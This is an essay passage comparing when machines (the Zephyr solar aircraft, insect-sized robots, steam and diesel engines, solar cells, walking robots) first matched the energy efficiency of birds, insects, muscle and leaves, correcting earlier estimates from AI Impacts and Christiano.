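The Zephyr's batteries recharge from sunlight every day to power the aircraft at night, as AALTO's *Solar-Powered Flight and Payload* explains. The calculation counts only one charge for the whole 56,000 km, leaving out every recharge and the sunlight that drives the motors directly during the day. It also gives the flight's duration as 26 days, which was the previous record. The flight lasted 64 days, according to the U.S. Army's *APNT/Space CFT concludes high altitude experimentation* (2022). This mistake doesn't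 affect the result, because the calculation doesn't use the duration. Leaving out the duration is a flaw, because the same aircraft would have scored twice as well by staying up twice as long and covering twice the distance, without becoming any more efficient.

One can estimate the missing energy use from the design of similar aircraft. In *General Design Considerations for Solar-Electric High-Altitude Long-Endurance Aircraft*, Bierig, Nikodem and Rothe (2024) worked through an example aircraft that carries 3.7 kg and needs 58 watts of electricity per square metre of wing. They put the lightest aircraft of the Zephyr's type at 2.5 kg per square metre. The power needed per square metre is proportional to the load per square metre raised to the exponent 1.5, so an aircraft that light needs about 13 watts per kilogram. A 75 kg aircraft would therefore need roughly one kilowatt, day and night.

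The Zephyr flew for about 1,500 hours, so its motors probably used around 1,500 kilowatt-hours. AI Impacts counted less than 1% of that. Correcting the energy use gives about 0.8 kg·m/J, or a cost of transport of 0.13, which is slightly lower than the 747's middle value and nearly three times the albatross's.

This figure also uses distance over the ground. The Zephyr averaged 10 metres per second over the ground, but an aircraft like the one in the example must fly at about 22 metres per second through the thin air at 60,000 feet to stay up. Circling and headwinds could account for the difference. The Zephyr's cost of transport through the air would be about 0.06, which fits the example's lift-to-drag ratio of about 27 and its 57% efficiency in turning electricity into useful thrust.

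AI Impacts also left out the wind energy that the albatross uses, but the albatross differs from the Zephyr because it must eat, and it needs more food the farther it flies. The Zephyr uses no food or fuel. If sunlight counts as free, the Zephyr's efficiency is infinite. If sunlight counts in full, with cells that convert 28% of it, the aircraft's cost of transport through the air is about 0.2. Neither method gives 111.7 kg·m/J. The electricity delivered to the motors is probably the most useful measure, since it shows how well the aircraft flies.

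### When aeroplanes caught up

The date of efficiency parity depends mostly on which animal one chooses and whether it gets help from the wind.

| Organism | Its cost of transport | First machine above to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly, flapping | 1.2–2.1 | Wright Flyer, 1903 (0.8) |
| Ordinary small birds, flapping | about 0.4–1.0 | Wright Flyer, 1903 (0.8) |
| Bar-tailed godwit | 0.17–0.28 | P-51 Mustang, 1940 (0.27) |
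| Wandering albatross, wind not counted | 0.046 | Airbus Zephyr, by 2022 (about 0.06, from electricity) |

Aeroplanes were at first three to five times less efficient than the best of the birds that power their own flight, and became about equal to them in roughly four decades. The Vimy was already within about a factor of three of the godwit in 1917. The match with the albatross is the weakest of the four because it compares a calculated figure for electricity with a measured one for food, and airspeed with ground speed.

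The P-51 is a slightly odd choice for the aeroplane that matched a bird's efficiency, since it was designed for speed and cruised many times faster than a godwit. Data on airliners roughly support the date. The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR (2005) found that the last piston-engined airliners, from the 1950s, burned no more fuel per seat than the average jet of 2005. They were at least twice as efficient as the first jets. Airlines accepted the jets' higher fuel use in exchange for speed, so aircraft became less efficient for a while even though engineers already knew how to do better.

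AI Impacts also noticed in 2020 that all its entries fell within two orders of magnitude on mass times distance per joule, and took this as some evidence of a natural limit. The physics of level flight explains the narrow range, because the cost of transport depends only on the lift-to-drag ratio and the share of energy that becomes useful work. The lift-to-drag ratio runs from about 5 for the Flyer to 70 for the best gliders, and the share of energy that becomes useful work runs from 7% in a swallow to about a third in an airliner. The cost of transport is therefore 2.9 with the worst values and 0.04 with the best, a range of just under two orders of magnitude. A first aeroplane could not have been a thousand times less efficient than a bird, because with that much drag or that little useful work it could not have taken off.

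### Insect-sized robots

Fernandez wanted to include very small drones but could not find data on them. They are a useful test because a bee-sized machine lacks the advantages that help a 747. At that scale, the air's viscosity causes relatively more drag, motors waste more of their energy, and there is little room for fuel.

Robert Wood's laboratory at Harvard built RoboBee, a robot of about 80 milligrams whose ceramic strips bend under a voltage to flap its two wings. In 2013 it hovered and steered, but it drew electricity through a thin wire. A four-winged version flew without a wire in 2019. It weighed 259 milligrams, including its solar cells and electronics, and used 110 to 120 milliwatts, or about 440 watts per kilogram. Its builders reported that it got about as much lift per watt as bees do.

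That means the machine and the insects hover equally efficiently, counting electricity for the machine and food energy for the insects. The figures for insects vary a great deal. The butterfly whose data Fernandez used for his monarch estimate uses at least 230 watts per kilogram when it flaps hard, and bees, which hover, use more.

Robots are much further from matching insects in endurance. The 2019 robot stayed up for less than a second at a time and needed lamps about three times as bright as full sunlight. In 2025, MIT engineers led by Kevin Chen reported a 750-milligram flapping robot that hovered for 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes), far longer than earlier robots of its size, but it got its power through a wire. AI Impacts cites a calculation that a monarch with 140 milligrams of fat can flap for about 11 hours, and one tagged butterfly covered 426 km in a day.

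Most of that gap comes from how much energy each can carry. Fat stores about 38 megajoules per kilogram, while the Zephyr's exceptionally good batteries store 1.6. A robot that used as much power as a monarch flapping vigorously, 0.14 watts, and carried 140 milligrams of those batteries in place of the fat would run out of energy after about 26 minutes, even if its wings and motors were as good as the butterfly's. Madhu Sridhar, who studied how monarchs save energy by rising and falling as they fly, hoped to help build a small drone that could fly for as long as a migrating monarch. The migration can be 3,000 km long, farther than the best drones of that kind could fly, according to UAH's *Undulating flight saves Monarchs energy, says award-winning study with drone implications*.

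## How efficient were the first engines compared with muscle?

The Wright Flyer's engine turned about a quarter of the energy in its petrol into work, roughly the same fraction that muscle gets from food. Engineers had taken almost two centuries to reach that efficiency. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 turned less than 1% of the energy in its coal into work, yet he and his rivals built about a hundred like it within twenty years.

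### How muscle turns food into work

Muscle turns fuel into movement in two steps. Mitochondria, small structures inside the cell, burn fat and sugar to make ATP, a molecule that carries energy around the cell. Filaments of the protein myosin then split the ATP, grip neighbouring filaments and pull on them, and many such pulls shorten the muscle. Physiologists still don't fully understand how splitting ATP produces the pull, according to *From Cycling Between Coupled Reactions to the Cross-Bridge Cycle*.

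For heart muscle, *An Equivocal Final Link* estimates that 80% of the food's usable energy reaches the ATP and at most 20% of the ATP's energy becomes work, so at most 16% overall. Nearly all its data come from rats and mice. A modelling study, *Cardiac muscle regulatory units are predicted to interact stronger than neighboring cross-bridges*, cites 60–70% for the step from ATP to work. But that figure includes energy the muscle stores while pulling without shortening, when it moves nothing. Engine efficiency counts only work done, so 16% is the fairer figure here.

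Human leg muscles are more efficient. Cyclists on a high-carbohydrate diet turn about 20.4% of the energy they use into work at the pedals, and those on a lower-carbohydrate diet 19.6%, according to *Is the Response of Human Energy Expenditure to Increased Physical Activity*. These are gross efficiencies, which count the energy the body would have used at rest. Gross efficiency rises with effort because resting use becomes a smaller share of the total, according to *Reliability of low-power cycling efficiency in energy expenditure phenotyping*. A cyclist who delivers 150 watts at 20% efficiency uses 750 watts, perhaps 90 of which the body would have used at rest. Excluding those 90 watts raises the efficiency to about 23%, so "a quarter" is a reasonable round figure for working muscle.

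A horse also has to eat when it isn't working. James Watt based his unit of power on mine horses that walked in circles to drive pumps. The Henry Ford's *Horse Power* gives his figure as 33,000 foot-pounds a minute (746 watts) over a ten-hour day, or 27 megajoules of work. That was probably generous, and horses on heavy pumping worked fewer hours. Ptak (2011), in *the incredible and useless dog engines of 1895 and 1939 continued*, quotes the engine builder Thomas Savery, who wrote in 1702 that an owner had to keep ten or twelve horses to have two working at all times. At Watt's rate, each horse would average only 11 to 13 megajoules of work a day.

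A 500-kg horse needs about 70 megajoules of digestible feed a day at rest. If its muscles are 25% efficient, doing 12 megajoules of work takes another 48 megajoules of feed, so the horse turns about 10% of its digested food into work. Ten hours at Watt's one horsepower would raise that to 15%. Horses digest only about 60% of hay and oats, so as shares of all the feed eaten, the two figures fall to about 6% and 9%.

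### Two centuries of engines

Early engineers rated a pumping engine by its "duty", the pounds of water it lifted one foot for each bushel (84 lb) of coal. Carr (2011), in *Rediscovering Reciprocating Steam*, converts duty into efficiency by assuming the coal held about 25 megajoules per kilogram, a modern British average. The best British coal holds up to 30% more, which would lower the efficiencies based on duty. The table uses his conversion for the pumping engines and the 1860s steamship.

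| Engine | Date | Fuel energy turned into work |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's first engines | from 1712 | 0.5–0.8% |
| Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine, Long Benton | 1774 | 1.4% |
| Watt engines in Cornwall | 1790s | 2–4% |
| Best Cornish pumping engines | by the 1840s | 11–20% |
| Typical ocean steamship | 1860s | 4–5% |
| Otto's four-stroke gas engine | 1876 | about 15% |
| Diesel's engine | 1897 | 26% |
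| Best steam engines | early 20th century | 25% |

Nobody seems to have recorded how much coal the 1712 engine burned. The lower figure for its efficiency comes from Visualizing Energy's *Maximum efficiencies of engines and turbines, 1700-2000*, which draws mostly on the work of Vaclav Smil. The higher figure is the average of fifteen engines near Newcastle, whose duties the engineer John Smeaton worked out in 1769. According to Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844), the best of the fifteen had more than twice the duty of the worst, although all worked on the same principle.

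Newcomen's engine filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed cold water into it. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, and the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down. The spray also cooled the cylinder, so much of the next charge of steam was wasted reheating it. Rolt and Allen (1977) explain in *The Steam Engine of Thomas Newcomen* that Newcomen thought a boiler made steam in proportion to the water in it, when the rate actually depends on the area that the fire heats. He therefore built a boiler over six feet high with a base only 4 feet 4 inches across. It made steam too slowly, and the engine had to pause after each stroke while the steam built up again.

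Smeaton reached 1.4% without any new principle, by using better-bored cylinders and better seals and choosing size and stroke carefully. Watt improved the engine by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder stayed hot. How much this saved is a little uncertain. Carr calculates 4.7% for one engine of 1792, but from figures that Watt supplied. Pole gives average duties for Watt's Cornish engines that come to 2.8% in 1793 and 2.2% in 1798. The 1798 figure is from a committee's count after a dispute over performance. The best engine whose record Pole trusted reached 3.9%. Watt inspected it and reportedly declared that no further improvement could be expected. Pole writes that engineers had raised its duty four- or five-fold within half a century.

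That is the source of the 11–20% in the table. The range is wide because the coal's heat content is unknown and Cornish engineers often used a heavier bushel of 94 lb. These were also the best engines in a county that published the duty of almost every engine, so they are a poor guide to ordinary practice. A typical steamship of the 1860s still burned five pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, according to *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023), and could not compete with sail on the run to China. Alfred Holt launched the *Agamemnon* in 1866 to compete on that route. Her compound engine, which expanded the same steam in two stages, needed roughly half as much coal.

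Engines that burn fuel inside the cylinder usually started out more efficient than the first steam engines. Visualizing Energy puts the efficiency of the petrol engine in Karl Benz's 1886 car at under 5%, although Nikolaus Otto's larger stationary engine had been about three times as efficient ten years earlier. Petrol engines reached about 30% by the 1950s.

### Why muscle can beat a heat engine

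A steam engine has a ceiling that muscle doesn't. Any engine that turns heat into work takes in heat at a high temperature and gives some of it up at a lower one, and in 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that the two temperatures limit how much of the heat can become work. In modern form, with temperatures in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273):

maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

Newcomen's steam was at about 100 °C (373 K). With cooling water at 15 °C (288 K), the highest possible efficiency was 1 − 288/373, or 23%. Even a perfect engine would therefore have been slightly less efficient than a cyclist's leg muscles. Newcomen's engine achieved between a thirtieth and a forty-fifth of that limit. Of every 100 units of heat, a perfect engine could have turned about 23 into work, and the design and construction of Newcomen's engine wasted about 22 of those.

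Watt's steam was hardly hotter, so his engines had much the same efficiency limit. Later builders raised the limit with stronger boilers, since steam at higher pressure is hotter. Rudolf Diesel raised it much further with an engine that compresses air until it is hot enough to ignite the fuel. The burning gas passes 1,500 °C, for which the formula gives a limit of more than 80%. Real diesel engines are far less efficient than this, partly because the gas is that hot only for an instant.

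The limit on heat engines doesn't apply to muscle, because muscle doesn't turn the food's energy into heat before doing work. A heat engine that released its waste heat at a body temperature of 37 °C would need a part at 140 °C or more to reach 25% efficiency, hot enough to cook the muscle. Muscle also loses energy at both steps, but these losses are chemical and mechanical.

### What it cost to lift a tonne of water

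On energy alone, nobody should have bought a Newcomen engine. The 1712 machine raised 10 gallons of water (45 kg) by 153 feet (46.6 metres) at each stroke and made 12 strokes a minute, according to The Hopkin Thomas Project's *The Newcomen Engine*. That is 4.2 kilowatts, or about 5.5 horsepower. (Carr gets 4.6 because he uses the smaller American gallon.)

Lifting one tonne of water 46.6 metres takes 0.46 megajoules (1,000 × 9.81 × 46.6 joules). An engine that is 0.8% efficient burns 57 megajoules of coal, about 2.3 kg, to do this. Horses that are 10% efficient need 4.6 megajoules of digested feed, about a twelfth as much energy.

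The result reverses when prices are taken into account. White's *Men and Mining in Warwickshire* (1970) reports that large coal sold at the pithead for 2.6 to 4 old pence (d) per hundredweight between 1687 and 1730 at Griff, a Warwickshire colliery that had one of the first Newcomen engines. *Annals of Coal Mining*, citing an eighteenth-century account, reports that before the engine Griff used more than fifty horses to raise water, at a cost of at least £900 a year. That is about £18 a year for each horse, or 12d a day. A horse working as Savery described would lift about 26 tonnes a day.

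| To lift one tonne of water 46.6 m | Newcomen engine | Horses |
|---|---|---|
| Work done | 0.46 MJ | 0.46 MJ |
| Efficiency | 0.8% | 10% |
| Energy consumed | 57 MJ of coal | 4.6 MJ of feed |
| Price of the energy | 0.002–0.003d per MJ | 0.10d per MJ |
| Cost | 0.12–0.18d | 0.46d |

A megajoule supplied to a horse cost 30 to 50 times as much as a megajoule of coal, but the engine used only about 12 times as much energy to do the same work. The horses' work therefore cost between two and a half and four times as much as the engine's. The comparison is a bit unfair to the horses because their price includes all their upkeep, not just hay and oats.

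In Griff's own accounts, the engine did better than this, never costing more than £150 a year, a sixth of what the horses had cost. At the prices in my table, the coal alone for an engine of the 1712 size running day and night would have cost £140 to £215 a year. But collieries could burn small coal that hardly anyone would buy, and a powerful engine didn't have to run all week. At Fresnes in northern France, fifty horses and twenty men had worked day and night to keep a mine dry. An engine with one attendant then cleared a week's water in 48 hours.

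An engine cost about £1,200, so Griff's saving of £750 a year would have repaid it in under two years. The owner at Austhorpe, near Leeds, did less well, paying the patent holders £250 a year to run and maintain an engine that burned out four boilers in about four years. Griff's engines also used 14.8% of the coal the colliery raised in 1728–29, although this share looks larger because rival pits were cutting into the colliery's sales at the time.

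Kitsikopoulos (2023), in *The Cost of Alternative Power Sources in the Late Eighteenth Century*, finds that Newcomen engines were soon cheaper than horses but could not match the very low running costs of wind and water. Mine owners still bought engines, presumably because many mines had no suitable stream nearby and pumps have to run even when the wind drops.

Coal was cheap only where it was mined. White cites an estimate that carrying it overland doubled its price about every two miles. Watt's engines sold best in Cornwall, where the tin and copper mines were far from any coalfield. His firm, Boulton and Watt, charged customers a share of the value of the coal they saved and collected nearly £180,000 from the county this way. The same saving was worth little at a coal mine. National Museums Scotland's *The Newcomen engine and its role in Britain's Industrial Revolution* describes an Ayrshire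 colliery that ordered a Newcomen engine as late as 1811, more than forty years after Watt's patent.

Whether a steam locomotive could compete with horses depended as much on the price of horse feed as on the price of coal. Oats cost at least 50% more in the 1810s than in the 1790s because Britain was at war with France, and *The Rail Revolution* (2022) argues that this is why several engineers tried steam locomotives then. Hauling was a harder job for steam than pumping a mine, because a locomotive has to carry its own fuel and boiler, but the locomotive was competing with horses that were expensive to keep during the war.

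### When engines matched muscle

Newcomen's engine was 30 to 50 times less efficient than working muscle and 12 to 20 times less efficient than a horse over a whole day.

The best Cornish engines passed the horse's 10% efficiency by the 1840s at the latest, about 130 years after Newcomen's first engine. Ordinary engines took longer. The typical steamship of the 1860s was still less than half as efficient as a horse, and compound engines like Holt's brought ships to about the horse's level.

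Engines first matched muscle itself in 1897, when Diesel's engine reached 26% efficiency in tests, 185 years after the first engine. Steam power did so a few years later. Using the 16% estimated for rodent heart muscle instead moves the date back only to 1876, when Otto's engine roughly equalled that figure. Modern power stations that use the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to raise steam for a second turbine turn more than 60% of their fuel's energy into work, over twice what muscle manages. An electric motor wastes little of the energy it receives, so even after the power station's losses it can deliver about twice as much work per joule of fuel as a muscle does per joule of food.

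### Power for its weight

Early engines were heavy for their power as well as inefficient. According to Carr, Smeaton's engine at Long Benton delivered 42 horsepower and its moving parts weighed 8½ tons. That is under 4 watts per kilogram, even without counting the boiler or the building. Working muscle gives something like 50 to 200 watts per kilogram, and more in short bursts. The weight was not a problem for Smeaton, because a mine pump did not need to be light.

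A 500 kg horse producing 746 watts gives 1.5 watts per kilogram, less than the engine's moving parts, because most of a horse is not pulling muscle. Nobody weighed the brickwork, but including the boiler would shrink or eliminate the engine's advantage.

Engines that had to move themselves needed to be far lighter. The Wrights' 1903 engine gave roughly 100 watts per kilogram, within the range of muscle. A modern car engine gives around 1,000, and the motor in an electric car several thousand at its peak. But a battery holds far less energy per kilogram than fat does, so an electric motor's lead over muscle is much smaller when the machine has to carry enough energy to work for hours.

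Some engineers build artificial muscles, materials that contract or bend like real muscle, such as the ceramic strips that flap RoboBee's wings. In 2025 a group at UNIST, a South Korean university, reported a soft magnetic muscle that did about 30 times as much work per unit of volume in one contraction as human muscle, though this doesn't measure efficiency. Many artificial muscles, such as coiled nylon threads and metal wires that change shape when warm, run on heat, so Carnot's limit applies to them as it did to Newcomen's engine. That limit is low over a modest temperature difference. These threads and wires typically turn only a few percent of the energy they receive into work, or less, which makes them closer in efficiency to Watt's engines than to leg muscle.

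## How did the first solar cells compare with leaves?

In 1883 the American inventor Charles Fritts built the first solar cell by covering a thin layer of selenium with a film of gold. Hecht (2021), in *Gerald Pearson*, puts its efficiency at less than 1%. Crops store about 1% of the sunlight that reaches a field in a year, so the first cell may have been nearly as efficient as a field of crops. But the two percentages measure different things, because a cell delivers electricity and a leaf stores chemical fuel.

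### Where a leaf loses energy

Zhu, Long and Ort (2010), in *Improving Photosynthetic Efficiency for Greater Yield*, calculated how much of the sunlight's energy healthy leaves of C3 and C4 plants could keep at each step, at 30 °C and the carbon dioxide level of the time. C3 plants, such as soybeans, wheat and rice, first build carbon dioxide into a molecule with three carbon atoms, while C4 plants, such as maize and sugar cane, first build it into one with four.

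| Energy remaining | C3 plants | C4 plants |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the leaf | 100% | 100% |
| Wavelengths the leaf can use | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Light the leaf absorbs | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| After the extra energy of blue light turns to heat | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Energy available for chemistry | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| Energy stored in sugar | 12.6% | 8.5% |
| After photorespiration | 6.5% | 8.5% |
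| After respiration | 4.6% | 6.0% |

Leaves use only light with wavelengths between about 400 and 700 nanometres, and more than half of the sun's energy lies outside that range, mostly in the infrared. They also reflect or let through about a tenth of the usable light, much of it green. A photon (the smallest packet of light) at the blue end of the range carries 75% more energy than one at the red end, but chlorophyll loses the extra as heat, leaving only as much energy as a red photon carries. Because of thermodynamic limits, the leaf can use at most 63% of that remaining energy.

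A C3 leaf needs at least eight photons to turn one molecule of carbon dioxide into sugar, and the sugar holds about 55% of the energy those photons made available. Rubisco, the enzyme that captures the carbon dioxide, sometimes picks up oxygen instead. A C3 plant loses about half of the energy it had stored when it processes the result, which is called photorespiration. C4 plants mostly avoid this by pumping carbon dioxide to the enzyme, but the pump raises the minimum from eight photons to twelve, so it is a net benefit only while carbon dioxide is scarce. According to *What is the maximum efficiency with which photosynthesis can convert solar energy* (2008), the C4 advantage will disappear as the concentration in the air nears 700 parts per million. Both kinds of plant burn at least 30% of their sugar to grow and stay alive.

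Real crops fall well short of these limits. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, soybeans grown in Illinois in 2002 stored about 1.5% of the energy in the sunlight they intercepted. The beans held 60% of that stored energy, so less than 1% of the sunlight's energy ended up in food. The best grasses store 7.8% of the energy in usable light, or about 3.8% of the energy in all the sunlight they intercept.

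Bright sun accounts for much of a leaf's inefficiency. In dim light a leaf uses more than 80% of the photons it absorbs, but in full sunlight it uses less than 10%, because its enzymes cannot keep up. Fields are also bare for part of the year. *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement* (Blankenship, Tiede and Barber, 2011) puts the yearly efficiency of crops at no more than about 1%, and that of microalgae in bioreactors at 3%.

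Part of the shortfall probably comes from plants' evolutionary history. Photosynthesis uses two light-absorbing systems in series that absorb much the same colours, so they compete for light. Blankenship and colleagues estimate that this cuts efficiency nearly in half compared with two systems tuned to different parts of the spectrum. They suggest that photosynthetic organisms inherited some of their chemistry from ancestors that did not use light. Natural selection also did not favour plants for producing the most biomass per square metre.

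### Where a silicon cell loses energy

A photon can free an electron in silicon only if it carries a certain minimum energy, called the band gap. Photons with less energy pass through, which wastes about a fifth of the sunlight's energy. Photons with more lose the excess as heat, which wastes nearly another third. Just under half of the energy remains, compared with 37.2% at the same stage in a leaf.

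A freed electron can also fall back into place before it reaches the wires, which physicists call recombination. Some recombination is unavoidable, because any material that absorbs light must also emit it. In *Detailed Balance Limit of Efficiency of p-n Junction Solar Cells*, Shockley and Queisser (1961) calculated the highest possible efficiency of a cell whose only recombination is the kind that emits light. Their limit is about 32% for a cell made of one light-absorbing material in ordinary sunlight. Silicon also has an unavoidable loss in which the falling electron passes its energy to a second electron instead of emitting light. This lowers silicon's limit to 29.4%, the target named in research cited by *Highlights of mainstream solar cell efficiencies in 2025*.

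A solar energy textbook from TU Delft lists further losses that better engineering can reduce, including reflection, silicon too thin to absorb all the light, and shade from the metal contacts. By 2025 engineers had nearly eliminated some of these. The record silicon cell in *Solar Cell Efficiency Tables (Version 66)* (Green, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025) has no metal on its front and is 27.8% efficient. Its current is about 97% of what a perfect silicon cell could produce, so it wastes hardly any usable photons. Most of the remaining loss occurs because each electron delivers only about 58% of the band-gap energy to the circuit.

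At this point the leaf in theory still has 23.4% of the sunlight's energy available for chemistry, surprisingly close to the 27.8% that the record cell delivers. Most of the gap between leaves and cells opens up afterwards, when the plant makes sugar and uses some of it to stay alive, neither of which a solar cell does.

### From selenium to silicon

Fritts hoped that his plates would soon compete with coal-fired power stations. But selenium cells hardly improved for seventy years, and nobody could explain how they worked until physicists understood photons and electrons. Perlin reports in *The Invention Of The Solar Cell* that the head of photoelectricity at the American electrical company Westinghouse thought such cells would not interest practical engineers until they were at least fifty times as efficient.

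In February 1953 Daryl Chapin, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, was looking for a way to power telephone equipment in humid places, where batteries soon failed. He tested a commercial selenium cell in sunlight and found it was just under 0.5% efficient. His colleague Gerald Pearson gave him a silicon cell, which Pearson had made with the chemist Calvin Fuller while they were working on transistors, and it reached 2.3%.

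Improving Pearson's cell took about a year. According to the American Physical Society's *April 25, 1954* (2009), the cell contained lithium, which drifted through the silicon at room temperature and moved the junction, where the cell separates its charges, away from the light. Fuller suggested using arsenic and boron instead, which kept the junction close to the surface and made it easier to form good electrical contacts. Chapin also coated the shiny silicon with plastic to reduce reflection. The finished cell reached 6% efficiency, which engineers of the time considered necessary for a serious power source, and Bell demonstrated it on 25 April 1954 by running a toy Ferris wheel.

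| Device | Date | Sunlight turned into electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Fritts's selenium cell | 1883 | under 1% |
| Commercial selenium cell | 1953 | under 0.5% |
| Pearson's first silicon cell | 1953 | 2.3% |
| Bell Labs silicon cell | 1954 | 6% |
| University of New South Wales silicon cell | 1999 | 25.0% |
| Record silicon cell | 2026 | 28.1% |
| Record large silicon module | 2026 | 26.4% |
| Record perovskite-silicon cell | 2026 | 35.2% |

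The 2026 figures come from the latest edition of the efficiency tables, as reported in pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026). Chapin had calculated that an ideal silicon cell would reach 23%, and engineers passed that figure before the end of the century. The perovskite-silicon cell can exceed the 32% limit because it stacks two materials. The upper material, a crystal called a perovskite, absorbs the high-energy photons and wastes less of their energy as heat, and the silicon beneath absorbs the rest.

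Laboratories measure these records under standard conditions, with light of 1,000 watts per square metre and the cell at 25 °C. The perovskite-silicon record is for a cell of one square centimetre, and a module of 1.7 square metres reached 29.4%. Most panels on sale convert between 20 and 24% of the light to electricity.

### Electricity and stored fuel

To put cells and leaves on equal terms, Blankenship and colleagues imagined using a panel's electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. This is a fair match for photosynthesis, because splitting water stores almost the same energy per electron as making sugar from carbon dioxide and water. They multiplied three numbers:

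panel efficiency × yearly average relative to peak × electrolyser efficiency = 0.18 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 14%

The 18% efficiency was typical of commercial panels in 2011. If the panel's voltage doesn't suit the electrolyser (the device that splits the water), the overall efficiency falls to 10 or 11%. That is still at least ten times the 1% that crops reach over a year, but only two or three times the 3.5% and 4.3% that C3 and C4 crops reach during their fastest growth. The yearly figure seems fairer for anyone who wants energy from a piece of land, because the panel also works in winter. A 22% panel would now give about 17% by the same calculation.

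By the same method, the selenium cell that Chapin tested, attached to a modern electrolyser, would have stored about 0.4% of the year's sunlight, a bit less than half of what crops store. Pearson's first silicon cell would have stored 1.7%, and the 1954 cell 4.6%, which is also the theoretical maximum for a C3 leaf. So solar cells passed ordinary crops in efficiency in 1953 and roughly equalled the best plants a year later.

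If a crop stores 1% of the energy in sunlight, burning it in a power station that is 35% efficient would turn about 0.35% of the sunlight's energy into electricity. A selenium cell of 1953 already converted slightly more than that 0.35%, and a panel today converts about sixty times as much.

Researchers have also built systems that make fuel or biomass from sunlight. In 2016 a Stanford group converted 30% of the energy in light to hydrogen for 48 hours, but used an expensive three-layer cell and light concentrated about fortyfold. The same year a Harvard group grew bacteria on carbon dioxide and hydrogen from electrolysis, and stored about half of the electrical energy in the bacteria. Powered by an 18% efficient solar panel, this system would convert about 10% of the energy in sunlight to biomass, ten times what a crop converts over a year. The bacteria needed pure carbon dioxide to reach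 this efficiency, whereas plants take theirs from the air.

### The energy cost of panels and leaves

Christiano's survey puts solar panels about one order of magnitude ahead of plants on efficiency, which agrees with these figures, but about four orders of magnitude behind on energy payback time, which is how long a device must run to return the energy spent on making it. Christiano estimated payback time from price. Large solar installations cost about $1 per watt, and at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour a dollar buys 20 kilowatt-hours. A one-watt panel would need 20,000 hours of full sun to generate that much, or about 4,000 days at five hours a day. He compared this with water plants that double in about half a day, which is 8,000 times faster.

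A panel's price is a poor measure of the energy used to make it, because the price also covers wages, land, transport and profit. Life-cycle studies add up the energy used at each stage, from refining the silicon to assembling the panel. They now generally find an energy payback time of about one year in Europe, roughly a tenth of Christiano's figure, and less in sunnier places. By convention, these studies count a panel's output as the fuel a power station would have burned to make the same electricity. If they counted the electricity itself, the payback time would be nearer three years.

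Half a day is also too short for the plants. The fastest known flowering plants, tiny floating duckweeds, take about a day or longer to double. A rough calculation for an ordinary leaf gives a similar result. One square metre of rice leaf contains 20 to 50 grams of dry matter, which holds 0.3 to 0.9 megajoules. On a summer day with 20 megajoules of sunlight, a leaf as efficient as the Illinois soybeans would store 0.3 megajoules, so it would take one to three days to store as much energy as it contains. This ignores roots and stems, but the soybeans' 1.5% already allows for what the plant burns in growing.

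With these figures, a panel takes 120 to 365 times as long as a leaf to produce as much energy as was used to make it, a gap of 2 to 2.6 orders of magnitude instead of 4. Counting a joule of electricity as only one joule would raise the gap to about 3 orders of magnitude at most. Early panels took much longer, a decade or more by 1970s estimates, so the gap was then around 3 to 3.6 orders of magnitude.

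Christiano's survey also overstates the size of a panel. It gives a weight of 40 pounds (18 kg) spread over about 10 square metres, and concludes that leaves are about 50 times lighter. A standard panel of that weight has 60 cells, each 156 millimetres square, and covers about 1.6 square metres including the frame. It therefore weighs about 11 kg per square metre, between 200 and 600 times as much as the rice leaf. The mistake doesn't affect the payback figure, which came from the price per watt.

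The survey's separate estimate that panels take 6 OOM more energy to make than leaves of the same area is too high. It assumes that ten square metres of leaf weigh 40 grams rather than 200 to 500, and it uses the food value of fresh spinach, which is mostly water. With both errors corrected, the leaves hold 1 to 2.5 kilowatt-hours. A one-year energy payback implies that ten square metres of panel take roughly 7,000 kilowatt-hours of fuel to make, so the gap is between 3 and 4 OOM.

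A leaf recovers the energy used to make it sooner than a panel does, and the plant can use the surplus to grow more leaves, but a panel lasts much longer. A panel that recovers its energy in one year produces about 25 times that energy over 25 years. The Illinois soybeans stored 17.7 megajoules per square metre of ground in a season. If each square metre of ground carried five square metres of leaf, as dense crops often do, that was only about four to ten times the energy in the leaves.

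## Do legged robots walk and run as cheaply as animals?

Walking robots matched human efficiency before they could do useful work, unlike aeroplanes and steam engines, which were useful long before they were as efficient as the best animals. In 2003, a two-legged robot at Cornell University used about as much energy for its weight and distance as a person does when walking. It could only walk forwards on a flat surface, and even at its best about 70% of attempts to start it failed. No robot ran a half-marathon faster than the human world record until 2026.

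### Why legs can be cheap

A walker on level ground ends its journey at the same height and speed at which it began, so physics sets no minimum on the work required. All the energy it uses goes into losses, and good legs lose little. The lifted leg swings forward from the hip like a pendulum, mostly under its own weight, while the leg on the ground acts like an upside-down pendulum. The body slows as it rises over the foot and speeds up as it comes down, storing energy as height and recovering it as speed. When an animal runs, its tendons stretch on landing and then recoil, which carries some of the energy of one step into the next.

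Toys that walk down a ramp without a motor work on the same principle, and inventors have made them since at least 1888. In the late 1980s Tad McGeer, an aeronautical engineer, began developing them into walking machines with knees, copying the Wright brothers, who learned to glide before they added an engine. *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2004) explains that these machines lose most of their energy when a foot hits the ground, and gravity replaces it. The work they need per unit of weight and distance therefore equals the slope of the ramp. In practice, the slope is about 2 to 10 degrees, or 0.03 to 0.2.

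The Cornell robot was one of these walkers with a small motor added. The motor compressed a spring that powered the push-off from one ankle as the other foot landed. The 12.7-kg machine drew 11 watts, including the power for its electronics, which gives a cost of transport (energy divided by weight times distance) of 0.2. About 3 of the 11 watts became work, and Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005) write in *Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* that even this was more than necessary. Pushing off just before the other foot lands could in principle cut the energy use to a quarter, but it needs more precise timing and a stronger ankle. They preferred to keep the control simple.

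### Where robots lose energy

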